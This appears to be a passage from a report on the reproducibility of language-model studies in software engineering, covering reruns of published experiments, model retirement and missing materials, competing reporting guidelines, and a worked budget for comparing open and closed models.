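The interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest rerun scores, so the test is slightly too strict. Even if nothing had changed, the published score would be the lowest or highest of the 31 scores (30 reruns and the original) about 6% of the time, and would then fail. A study that reports dozens of scores will therefore usually have a few failures by chance.

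| Subject of the study | Published scores inside the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 0 of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing log files | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

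The verdicts don't show how far the published scores were from the rerun scores. In the log-parsing study, most of the scores that failed missed by very little. One published score was 0.857, for example, and the lowest rerun score was 0.862. The study of security flaws did well partly because its results varied so much between runs. With one prompt, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so the published 75.2% fell within the range, as would almost any other plausible figure.

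Angermeir and colleagues note that the reruns of the regular-expression study at least showed the same trends, such as higher scores with ten attempts than with one. That is weak support, because a measure that counts the best of several attempts can't fall when a model gets more attempts.

For three of the studies, the team used `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, the version available at the time. Two of the original papers gave no version, and the third listed an older one from June 2023. The new results therefore reflect both the repetition and any change of model.

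### The code-translation study

The largest discrepancy was in *Lost in Translation* (2023), in which Pan and colleagues asked seven models to translate programs into other programming languages. They counted a translation as successful if it compiled, ran without errors and passed the existing tests. Angermeir and colleagues repeated only GPT-4's translations from Python and Go in the CodeNet dataset. They did this 15 times, at about $30 a run.

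| Original language | Published success rate | 95% interval of the reruns | Best rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | 56% |
| Go | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% | 55% |

Each rate covers 800 translations, so chance can't explain a gap of about 30 points. Pan and colleagues didn't name the GPT-4 snapshot they used. Angermeir and colleagues chose `gpt-4-0613`, the June 2023 snapshot, but the original study may have used the March one. The rerun therefore can't show that GPT-4 had got worse.

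The rerun also used a different test environment, because the original study didn't supply one for compiling and running all five languages. Angermeir and colleagues built their own from the versions listed in the paper. A missing library or a changed compiler option could make a correct translation fail.

The format of the answers is another possible cause. If Pan and colleagues wrote their software for the March snapshot's answers, the June snapshot's formatting marks could have made correct code fail, as they did in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4. Nobody has reported checking this. False failures do occur in this kind of test. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) sampled programs in the same way and describes 150 failed translations by GPT-4o. It also describes fixes for the causes its researchers identified, some of which depended on how a particular model wrote its output.

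Regrading the original translations in the rebuilt environment would help separate these explanations. If about 80% still passed, the environment would not be the cause. Rerunning the other models would also help, since a faulty environment should lower all their scores. Outsiders can't rerun either GPT-4 snapshot because OpenAI has retired both.

### Missing code and missing versions

Missing material prevented far more studies from being rerun than retired models did. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to use. Angermeir and colleagues list retired models as a problem for five of the 18 papers that had looked complete, two of which they could still partly run. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of retirement, because nobody found out whether the models were still available for the papers without code.

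Most of the other problems were not specific to language models. Six of the 18 had missing scripts or other files, and six had problems because the versions of software libraries weren't specified. Eight of the 85 papers also didn't name the model, writing only "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 gave the temperature. Even among a set of papers whose materials had earned an official badge from the conferences for being reusable, half no longer met the requirements about a year later.

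Angermeir and colleagues found no link between fixing the model version and a successful rerun. They list two of the five studies as having fixed the version, and they partly reproduced one of these two and one of the other three. However, they also write that one of the two, the code-summarisation study, never stated a version. In any case, five studies are too few to show a link. Even if both studies with a fixed version had succeeded and the other three had failed, that split would arise by chance one time in ten, so the result is not an argument against recording the version.

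Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, looked for such faults in 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They read the papers and inspected the published code and data, but did not rerun the experiments. Only 13.3% of the papers had none of these faults.

| Fault | All years | Earlier year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 35.9% | 28.7% (2023) | 40.2% |
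| Code missing, incomplete or not runnable | 35.5% | 44.1% (2023) | 31.4% |
| Versions of models, data or software not stated | 32.2% | 12.5% (2022) | 40.8% |
| Software environment not specified | 21.1% | 18.0% (2023) | 21.9% |
| Prompts, settings or weights missing | 9.2% | 14.0% (2023) | 5.9% |
| Data missing or poorly described | 8.0% | 11.8% (2023) | Under 6% |

There is no general decline. Problems with code became less common after 2023, although their share rose again from 22.8% in 2024. Unstated versions became much more common. The earlier papers come from many journals, conferences and preprints, while nearly all the later ones come from three top conferences that check code more carefully than most. This may explain much of the improvement in code, but it can't easily explain the increase in unstated versions, so that increase is probably real.

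Part of the rise in access problems may just reflect the popularity of closed models, because Siddiq and colleagues count dependence on a proprietary API as a fault.

Some of the shares are probably too low. Siddiq and colleagues say that 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, but they count only 59 papers with missing model details, a category that is supposed to include prompts. Half of the 34 papers from 2025 that had earned a badge for their materials still did not state versions, so the badges don't seem to have solved this problem either.

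### Reruns that mostly succeeded

Reruns can work well when the materials and the model are both available. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of FeedbackEval, a study of how models repair faulty Python programs using different kinds of feedback. The rerun used the original faulty programs, feedback and grading scripts for 394 tasks, and tested two of the original five models. The table shows the share of programs repaired at the first attempt, first in the original study and then in the rerun.

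| Feedback to the model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Results of failed tests | 61.7% → 60.4% | 65.0% → 66.6% |
| A plain request to fix the code | 58.2% → 57.5% | 63.5% → 62.5% |
| Output of a code checker | 55.6% → 54.1% | 58.9% → 55.9% |
| Comments from a simulated human reviewer | 50.1% → 50.2% | 55.8% → 56.0% |
| Average | 56.4% → 55.6% | 60.8% → 60.2% |

Average scores changed by less than a point. Results for smaller groups of tasks were less stable, and GPT-4o's score with test feedback on HumanEval fell from 85.6% to 78.7%. Lalonde and colleagues had to leave out one of the original experiments because its list of 100 randomly chosen tasks wasn't public. During the study, Anthropic announced that it would retire the Claude snapshot they were using, so they had to finish those runs before a deadline.

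*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) tested the same snapshot, `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, on all 164 HumanEval tasks in April and May and again in August. The snapshot solved 93% the first time and 92% the second, with the same outcome on 160 tasks. This is good evidence that it hadn't changed much, though a model that solves nearly every task would probably still do so after a small change.

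A third rerun produced lower scores than the original, and nobody has established why. As part of a study of prompting techniques, Rudyk and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment by Khojah and colleagues with GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average. Rudyk and colleagues used the model through OpenRouter and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. The cap probably didn't cause the drop, since they excluded tasks on which an answer had been cut off. They don't name the GPT-4o snapshot they used, so it may have differed from the one in the original experiment.

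### Published techniques against one prompt to a newer model

Many software engineering papers propose a technique built around a language model, such as a team of agents that write, test and revise a patch. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked whether a newer model could do as well without the technique. They chose 35 ICSE 2026 papers at random from 47 with usable data and affordable inputs, and compared each paper's published results with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

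A language model wrote two prompts for each paper. The first described the task and gave at least one example of an input and its correct output. The second also described the steps of the paper's technique. Sonnet 4.6 attempted each input once, without tools or feedback. Salsabil and colleagues graded the answers with each paper's own measures and compared the better prompt's results with the published ones.

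| Result | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt did better | 13 | 37% |
| Mixed results across datasets or measures | 9 | 26% |
| The published technique did better | 13 | 37% |

Salsabil and colleagues conclude that a single prompt can replace between 37% and 63% of the techniques. The upper figure includes all the mixed cases, so the lower one is the better summary. Even the lower figure may be too high. One of the 13 techniques it counts repairs code in 11 languages, and its published success rate on Java was 86%, while the better prompt reached only 66%. The prompt beat another of the techniques, which predicts when online discussions will turn hostile, by less than a point.

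The prompt did best on writing code, where it beat six of nine techniques, including all three that generated several solutions and picked one. It also beat three of the six techniques for repairing code. Techniques held up better when they gave the model information it couldn't work out from the input. One detector of flaws in blockchain programs, which used a separate tool to trace the relevant code, had an F1 score of 88.5%, compared with 40% for the better prompt. Describing such a technique in the prompt did not work as well as using the tool, and overall the prompts with the extra steps did no better than those without.

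The main weakness of the study is that Salsabil and colleagues didn't run the old techniques with Sonnet 4.6. The original papers used models ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so Sonnet 4.6 may have won simply because it is a stronger model. The study shows that many published results are no longer impressive, but the techniques behind them might still improve a newer model that beats them on its own.

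A budget of $15 per paper also limited the tests, covering the full dataset for only 15 of the 35 papers and 5–7% of it for four others. Salsabil and colleagues ran no significance tests, so some of the narrow results could be due to chance. However, Sonnet 4.6 was no longer a leading model when they finished, and a stronger model with access to tools would probably beat more of the techniques.

Contamination may have helped the newer model as well. The prompt won all four comparisons on HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark, scoring at least 99% each time. The same problems could have been in the older models' training data, so it is unclear how much of the difference contamination explains. The prompt also won both comparisons on the more recent LiveCodeBench, but that benchmark's contest problems could be in Sonnet 4.6's training data too.

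### Prompting techniques on older and newer models

Rudyk and colleagues avoided the main weakness of that study by testing the same techniques on an older and a newer model from each of three families. Each technique adds something to a plain request:

- **Worked examples** show two inputs with their correct outputs.
- **Step-by-step reasoning** tells the model to explain its answer one step at a time.
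- **Right and wrong reasoning** adds examples of both correct and scrambled explanations.
- **Reasoning in code** tells the model to express each step as code.

They dropped 23 of their 218 tasks because at least one answer was unusable. For the remaining 195, the table shows the change in the number of tasks each model solved compared with the plain request, averaged over three runs. The older model comes first.

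| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 (7B) | Mistral 7B → Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | +8.3 → +2.3 | −4.0 → +1.7 | +7.3 → +9.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −1.0 → −1.7 | −2.3 → −1.0 | +6.7 → −3.0 |
| Right and wrong reasoning | +6.7 → +7.7 | −3.7 → +4.7 | +4.3 → +9.7 |
| Reasoning in code | −6.0 → −2.7 | +0.3 → −1.3 | +5.3 → −3.3 |

The direction of the effect stayed the same in seven of the 12 comparisons and changed in five. Examples of right and wrong reasoning helped all three newer models, but asking for step-by-step reasoning helped none of them. These results fit the earlier finding of *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) that techniques designed for older models may help newer ones less, or even worsen their performance.

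In the table, worked examples made the older Qwen model worse and helped the newer one solve fewer than two additional tasks out of 195, yet Rudyk and colleagues write that the Qwen models continue to benefit substantially from them. With only three runs, several of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

The Mistral comparison is the least informative. The newer model has about 123 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion, so the changes in that column may come from size rather than newer training. Contamination is possible here too. Rudyk and colleagues chose models whose training data, as far as they could tell, ended before the benchmark was published in February 2024, but the tasks come from open-source projects that were already on GitHub.

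### Scores, rankings and gains

Published scores are the least likely of these findings to carry over to a new set-up. Lalonde and colleagues got almost the same scores when they reused the original materials and model, but the code translation results show that scores can change a lot when researchers have to rebuild part of the experiment.

Large gaps between models seem more likely to persist in reruns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by an average of 4.4 points in the original FeedbackEval study and by 4.6 in the rerun. In the code-translation study, GPT-4 would probably still have ranked first on CodeNet with the rerun's success rate of about 52%, since the runner-up, StarCoder, originally averaged 37.3%, but nobody reran StarCoder. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar argument about image recognition, where models that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better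 on others, even though the scores don't transfer.

A ranking can still change when the benchmark changes. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks that test how well agents make code run faster. Eight submissions appear on both, and the benchmarks order nine of the 28 possible pairs differently. One submission, based on GPT-5, moves five places between the two rankings. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, and the scoring rules explain only part of the difference in rankings.

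When alternatives score close together, their ranking often changes even in a careful rerun. FeedbackEval compared seven versions of a prompt, which scored between 47.4% and 52.6%. When Lalonde and colleagues repeated this, the standard prompt dropped from joint first to fifth, and the version without repair guidelines rose from last to joint third. When they tried to extend the study to Java, they also could not confirm the original order of the feedback types. The model repaired 41 of 50 programs with logical errors when given test results and 43 when given a plain request. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the Java test used a different model and different kinds of errors.

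The gain from a technique is less likely to be reproduced than a large gap between models, because it is usually smaller and depends on what the model can already do. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in Khojah and colleagues' original experiment but by 1.3 in the rerun, although the three prompts tested in both studies ranked in the same order. The code-summarisation study proposed adding facts about the code to the prompt. When Angermeir and colleagues reran it on a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the added facts still improved the summaries slightly for Java but made them worse for Python and PHP.

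A reader of a 2024 paper can therefore put some trust in one named model's 20-point lead over another, but needs new evidence before using the paper's prompting technique with a current model. The lead may still be the less useful finding, because the developers may have retired both models by now.

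## Rules for designing and reporting a comparison

Many of the studies that nobody could rerun lacked code, data or version details that the original researchers could have supplied. In software engineering, the discussion of how to prevent this began in December 2023 with a short paper, *Breaking the Silence* (Sallou, Durieux and Panichella, 2023). It named three threats to studies that use language models: closed models, test data that leaks into training, and results that others can't reproduce. It also advised both researchers and model providers, using test generation as its example.

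### The eight guidelines

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised in May 2026) gives much more detailed rules. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for advice that researchers can depart from if they briefly explain why. The rules vary with the type of study, and the table shows the main ones for benchmarking.

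| Guideline | Required | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the use of models | Models tested and tasks | Purpose |
| Version and configuration | Exact version, settings and dates, in the paper itself | Default values, checksums, quantisation, reasons for choosing each model |
| System and prompts | All prompts, benchmark version and any changes to it, summary of the agent's tools | Full tool descriptions, details of the test software |
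| Session traces | – | Logs of prompts and answers, step-by-step records of representative agent runs |
| Benchmarks and metrics | A reason for each choice, statistical tests when comparing models | Repeated runs, a reason for their number, an analysis of failures |
| Open model | At least one among those tested | Instructions for rerunning the study |
| Human validation | – | Human checks when creating or adapting a benchmark |
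| Limitations | Contamination, the benchmark's scope, how far results apply to real work | Remedies, such as later reruns |

Much of the advice added since 2023 concerns agents. Researchers now have to describe any context files, which are standing instructions such as a project's `AGENTS.md`. They should also publish the exact descriptions of the agent's tools, because their wording and order influence which tool a model picks. Baltes and colleagues write for researchers and reviewers, so they leave out the earlier advice to providers. That is a loss, because only providers can keep old snapshots available or disclose changes to their serving systems.

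Their sample statement for a GPT-4 study follows the version rule in a few lines. It gives the snapshot, the service, four settings, the date and the system fingerprint, a code from OpenAI that identifies the backend configuration. A new fingerprint shows that the configuration has changed, but nobody can use an old one to restore the earlier configuration.

The rules on reporting how a model is hosted are less clear. One summary makes this mandatory, while the detailed text makes it mandatory only for studies that measure speed and recommends it otherwise. Hosts differ enough to justify the stricter rule.

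When reporting limitations, researchers must state whether they checked that their results hold for other models and at other times. Baltes and colleagues also criticise papers that list generic threats, such as randomness or contamination, without explaining how each one affects the study.

### Two other proposals

Michaelov and colleagues offer a much shorter checklist for papers in any field:

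1. Does a main claim depend on a model behaving the same way beyond the reported runs?
2. Is the system clearly identified, stable and available for others to test?
3. Does the paper give enough information about the model to support this type of claim?

Researchers who answer "yes" to the first question must also answer the other two, and they need a strong justification for answering "no" to the second. For a closed model, the answer to the second question is normally "no", even if the paper names a dated snapshot, because a "yes" would require the provider to guarantee that the whole system is stable, including its filters and sampling code.

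In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) focuses mainly on the tasks and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, whoever publishes a score should also publish the results of a manual review of the benchmark, any requirements that are tested but not stated in the tasks, the checks for leaked answers and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should give a second score for that part.

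OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro don't meet this standard. OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so readers can't recalculate a score without the faulty tasks. Ganhotra applies the same standard to private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but didn't disclose what the benchmark contains or how it was checked.

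| | Baltes and colleagues | Michaelov and colleagues | Ganhotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The whole study | Whether the model can support the claim | Whether the tasks are sound |
| Who has to act | Authors and reviewers | Authors, reviewers and conference organisers | Anyone who publishes a score |
| Closed models | Acceptable beside an open one | Best avoided for most scientific claims | Same rule as for other models |
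| If information is missing | Usually a minor revision | Possible grounds for rejection | The score shouldn't appear |

Under all three proposals, a score is incomplete without a record of how it was produced, but a study can satisfy one proposal and fail another. A test of an open-weight model on the original SWE-bench Verified could pass Michaelov and colleagues' checklist but would fail Ganhotra's rule if it ignored the faulty tasks. A test of `gpt-4o` on a carefully audited benchmark could satisfy Ganhotra's rule but fail the checklist, because the alias doesn't identify a snapshot.

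The real disagreement is about closed models, where Baltes and colleagues' position suits buyers and Michaelov and colleagues' stricter one suits scientists.

### One open-weight model as a baseline

The most common advice is to add an open-weight model to a study of closed ones. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) did this in its study of 465 agent-written code changes, running a fixed revision of one open-weight model locally alongside two commercial models.

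The open model keeps part of the study repeatable and serves as a control. If a later team reruns the model and gets the same score, the tasks, scaffold and grading software probably still work as they did.

A matching baseline doesn't confirm the closed model's score, which could still reflect a temporary serving fault or a grader that mishandled that model's format. Saved outputs are more useful here because others can regrade them, but they can't prove which model wrote the patches.

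A weak baseline has further problems. Baltes and colleagues' examples include CodeBERT, a small model from 2020. A model that solves 5% of 500 tasks produces only 25 passing patches, too few to test well whether the grader accepts correct work. Its results also give very little evidence of how close the best open-weight models are to the best closed ones. A mid-sized model is good enough as a control, but supporting a claim about that gap requires testing leading open-weight models from several developers.

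Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to study an open-weight model whenever possible. They accept a closed model as an unstable upper baseline, which shows only that some system has reached that score. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics, similarly tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

### What to record

The table combines these rules with the sources of error that earlier sections measured.

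| Item | Closed model | Open-weight model on a host | Open-weight model run by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Snapshot, plus any fingerprint | Name sent to the host, and the release it claims to serve | Exact revision and checksum of the weights |
| Dates | Start and end of every run | Start and end of every run | Download date, and start and end of every run |
| Host | Developer's service or named reseller | Host, and whether an aggregator could switch to another | Type and number of chips |
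| Backend | API version and request format; the rest is unknown | Whatever the host discloses, and the request format | Software, version and launch options |
| Quantisation | Unknown | Host's stated precision, and the result of any check | Number of bits and method |
| Chat template | Unknown; record any system prompt sent | Whether token counts fit the official template | Template file |
| Settings | All values sent, reasoning effort, known defaults | The same, and whether the host obeys them | The same, plus the backend's own defaults |
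| Scaffold | Version, prompts, tools, context files, step and token limits | Same | Same |
| Resources | Guaranteed and maximum memory, processors, time limit, network access | Same | Same |
| Benchmark | Version, task list, changes to tests | Same | Same |
| Raw outputs | Patches, logs, errors and retries | Same | Same, plus token probabilities if storage allows |

Evaluators should write "unknown" where a provider discloses nothing, because a blank could also mean they forgot to look. For the first two kinds of model, they should also save a few hundred short responses to use in later tests of the endpoint.

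### A worked design for six models

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has $6,000 to find out whether closed models fix more bugs than open-weight ones, and each attempt costs $1. The evaluator should choose three closed and three open-weight models from six unrelated families, using a written rule such as "each developer's most expensive general model on 1 December".

The main test has a budget of $3,600. The table shows four ways to spend it, with 95% margins of error in percentage points. These margins hold if two models disagree on 20% of tasks and rerunning the models adds twice as much standard error as the choice of tasks. Within each kind of model, true scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points between families.

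| Design | Gap between two named models | Gap between open and closed models in general |
|---|---|---|
| 6 models, 600 tasks, 1 run | ±3.6 | ±10.3 |
| 6 models, 300 tasks, 2 runs | ±3.9 | ±10.4 |
| 6 models, 120 tasks, 5 runs | ±4.8 | ±10.6 |
| 8 models from 8 families, 450 tasks, 1 run | ±4.1 | ±8.0 |

With a fixed number of attempts, new tasks are more informative than repeated runs, which become worthwhile when the evaluator runs out of sound tasks. For the general question, neither matters nearly as much as adding two families. An evaluator who can't go beyond six models should use the first design and divide the whole budget like this:

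| Purpose | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Try two prompt formats on practice tasks | 6 models × 25 tasks × 2 | $300 |
| Main test in a common scaffold | 6 models × 600 tasks | $3,600 |
| Second run, to measure chance variation | 6 models × 100 tasks | $600 |
| Second scaffold | 6 models × 100 tasks | $600 |
| Second host for the open-weight models | 3 models × 100 tasks | $300 |
| Reserve for failed requests and price changes | – | $600 |

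The last three tests use the same 100 tasks, so the second run shows how much scores vary when nothing else changes. With only 100 tasks, each model's margin of error is about 9 points, so the scaffold and host checks can reliably detect only large effects. Before the main test, the evaluator should commit to the task list and the analysis in writing. Running all six models in the same week, in random order, prevents a temporary fault from coinciding with one model's entire test.

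Suppose that the closed models score 72%, 69% and 63%, and the open-weight models 66%, 60% and 57%. A sound conclusion would be:

> In the first week of December 2026, these three closed models resolved an average of 68% of 600 tasks, and these three open-weight models resolved 61%. The gap is 7 ± 2.1 points for tasks of this kind in this scaffold. The best open-weight model scored 3 points more than the weakest closed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

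The same data don't support the claim that closed models are better at fixing bugs. For closed and open-weight models in general, the gap is 7 ± 10.4 points once variation between model families is included, and that range includes zero.

### Evidence on compliance

Researchers often leave out details that reviewers consider essential. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers from three leading conferences and surveyed members of their review committees. Only 16% of the papers gave the exact model version, which 82% of the 89 reviewers in the analysis called essential. The median paper met 4.5 to 6 of 11 reporting criteria, depending on the year. Most of the papers probably date from before mid-2024, so they don't show whether Baltes and colleagues' guidelines work.

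According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), the share of papers that reported generation settings, such as temperature, rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. But for 39 of the 69 model-assisted research tasks that Gomes and colleagues examined, the papers mentioned no threat to validity from the model.

Compliance rates also depend on how strictly reviewers interpret a rule. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which covers the same 69 tasks, counts the model version as reported for 65 of them, or 94%. Korn and colleagues accepted only specific snapshots or dates and rejected labels such as "gpt-3.5", which probably explains much of the gap between 94% and their 16%, although the two samples of papers also differ. Nearly every paper could therefore satisfy a checklist that requires only "the version" and still not identify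 the model.

### Costs and objections

**Page limits.** Korn and colleagues suggest that page limits cause some of the omissions. This is plausible for long prompts, but a snapshot name takes less than a line. Baltes and colleagues allow most of the bulky material to go in a supplement, but supplements can disappear. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* found expired links in nine papers.

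Running more models takes money and energy, and providers can raise prices or limit requests before anyone repeats the study. Michaelov and colleagues argue, however, that a cheap experiment has little value if its conclusions are unreliable, and that many hosts now offer open-weight models at low prices. Few teams would spend $6,000 to check someone else's result, but a team could rerun one model on the 100-task subset for $100.

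Evaluators should check the provider's terms and the contents of their logs before they promise to release everything, because the terms may restrict what customers can publish and the logs may contain private code or personal data. Baltes and colleagues accept anonymised examples when full logs would reveal confidential material.

**Leaked answers.** Publishing successful patches makes a study easier to check, but future models may then train on the answers. Evaluators can reduce the damage by keeping some tasks private and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that can later help show whether a model has seen the data.

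Researchers can complete a checklist without making their study easier to repeat, and reusability badges haven't prevented this problem. Evaluation software could prevent some of it by automatically saving the model's snapshot name, settings and date with each request. Reviewers could then rerun a few tasks from the published files to find scripts that are missing despite a completed checklist.
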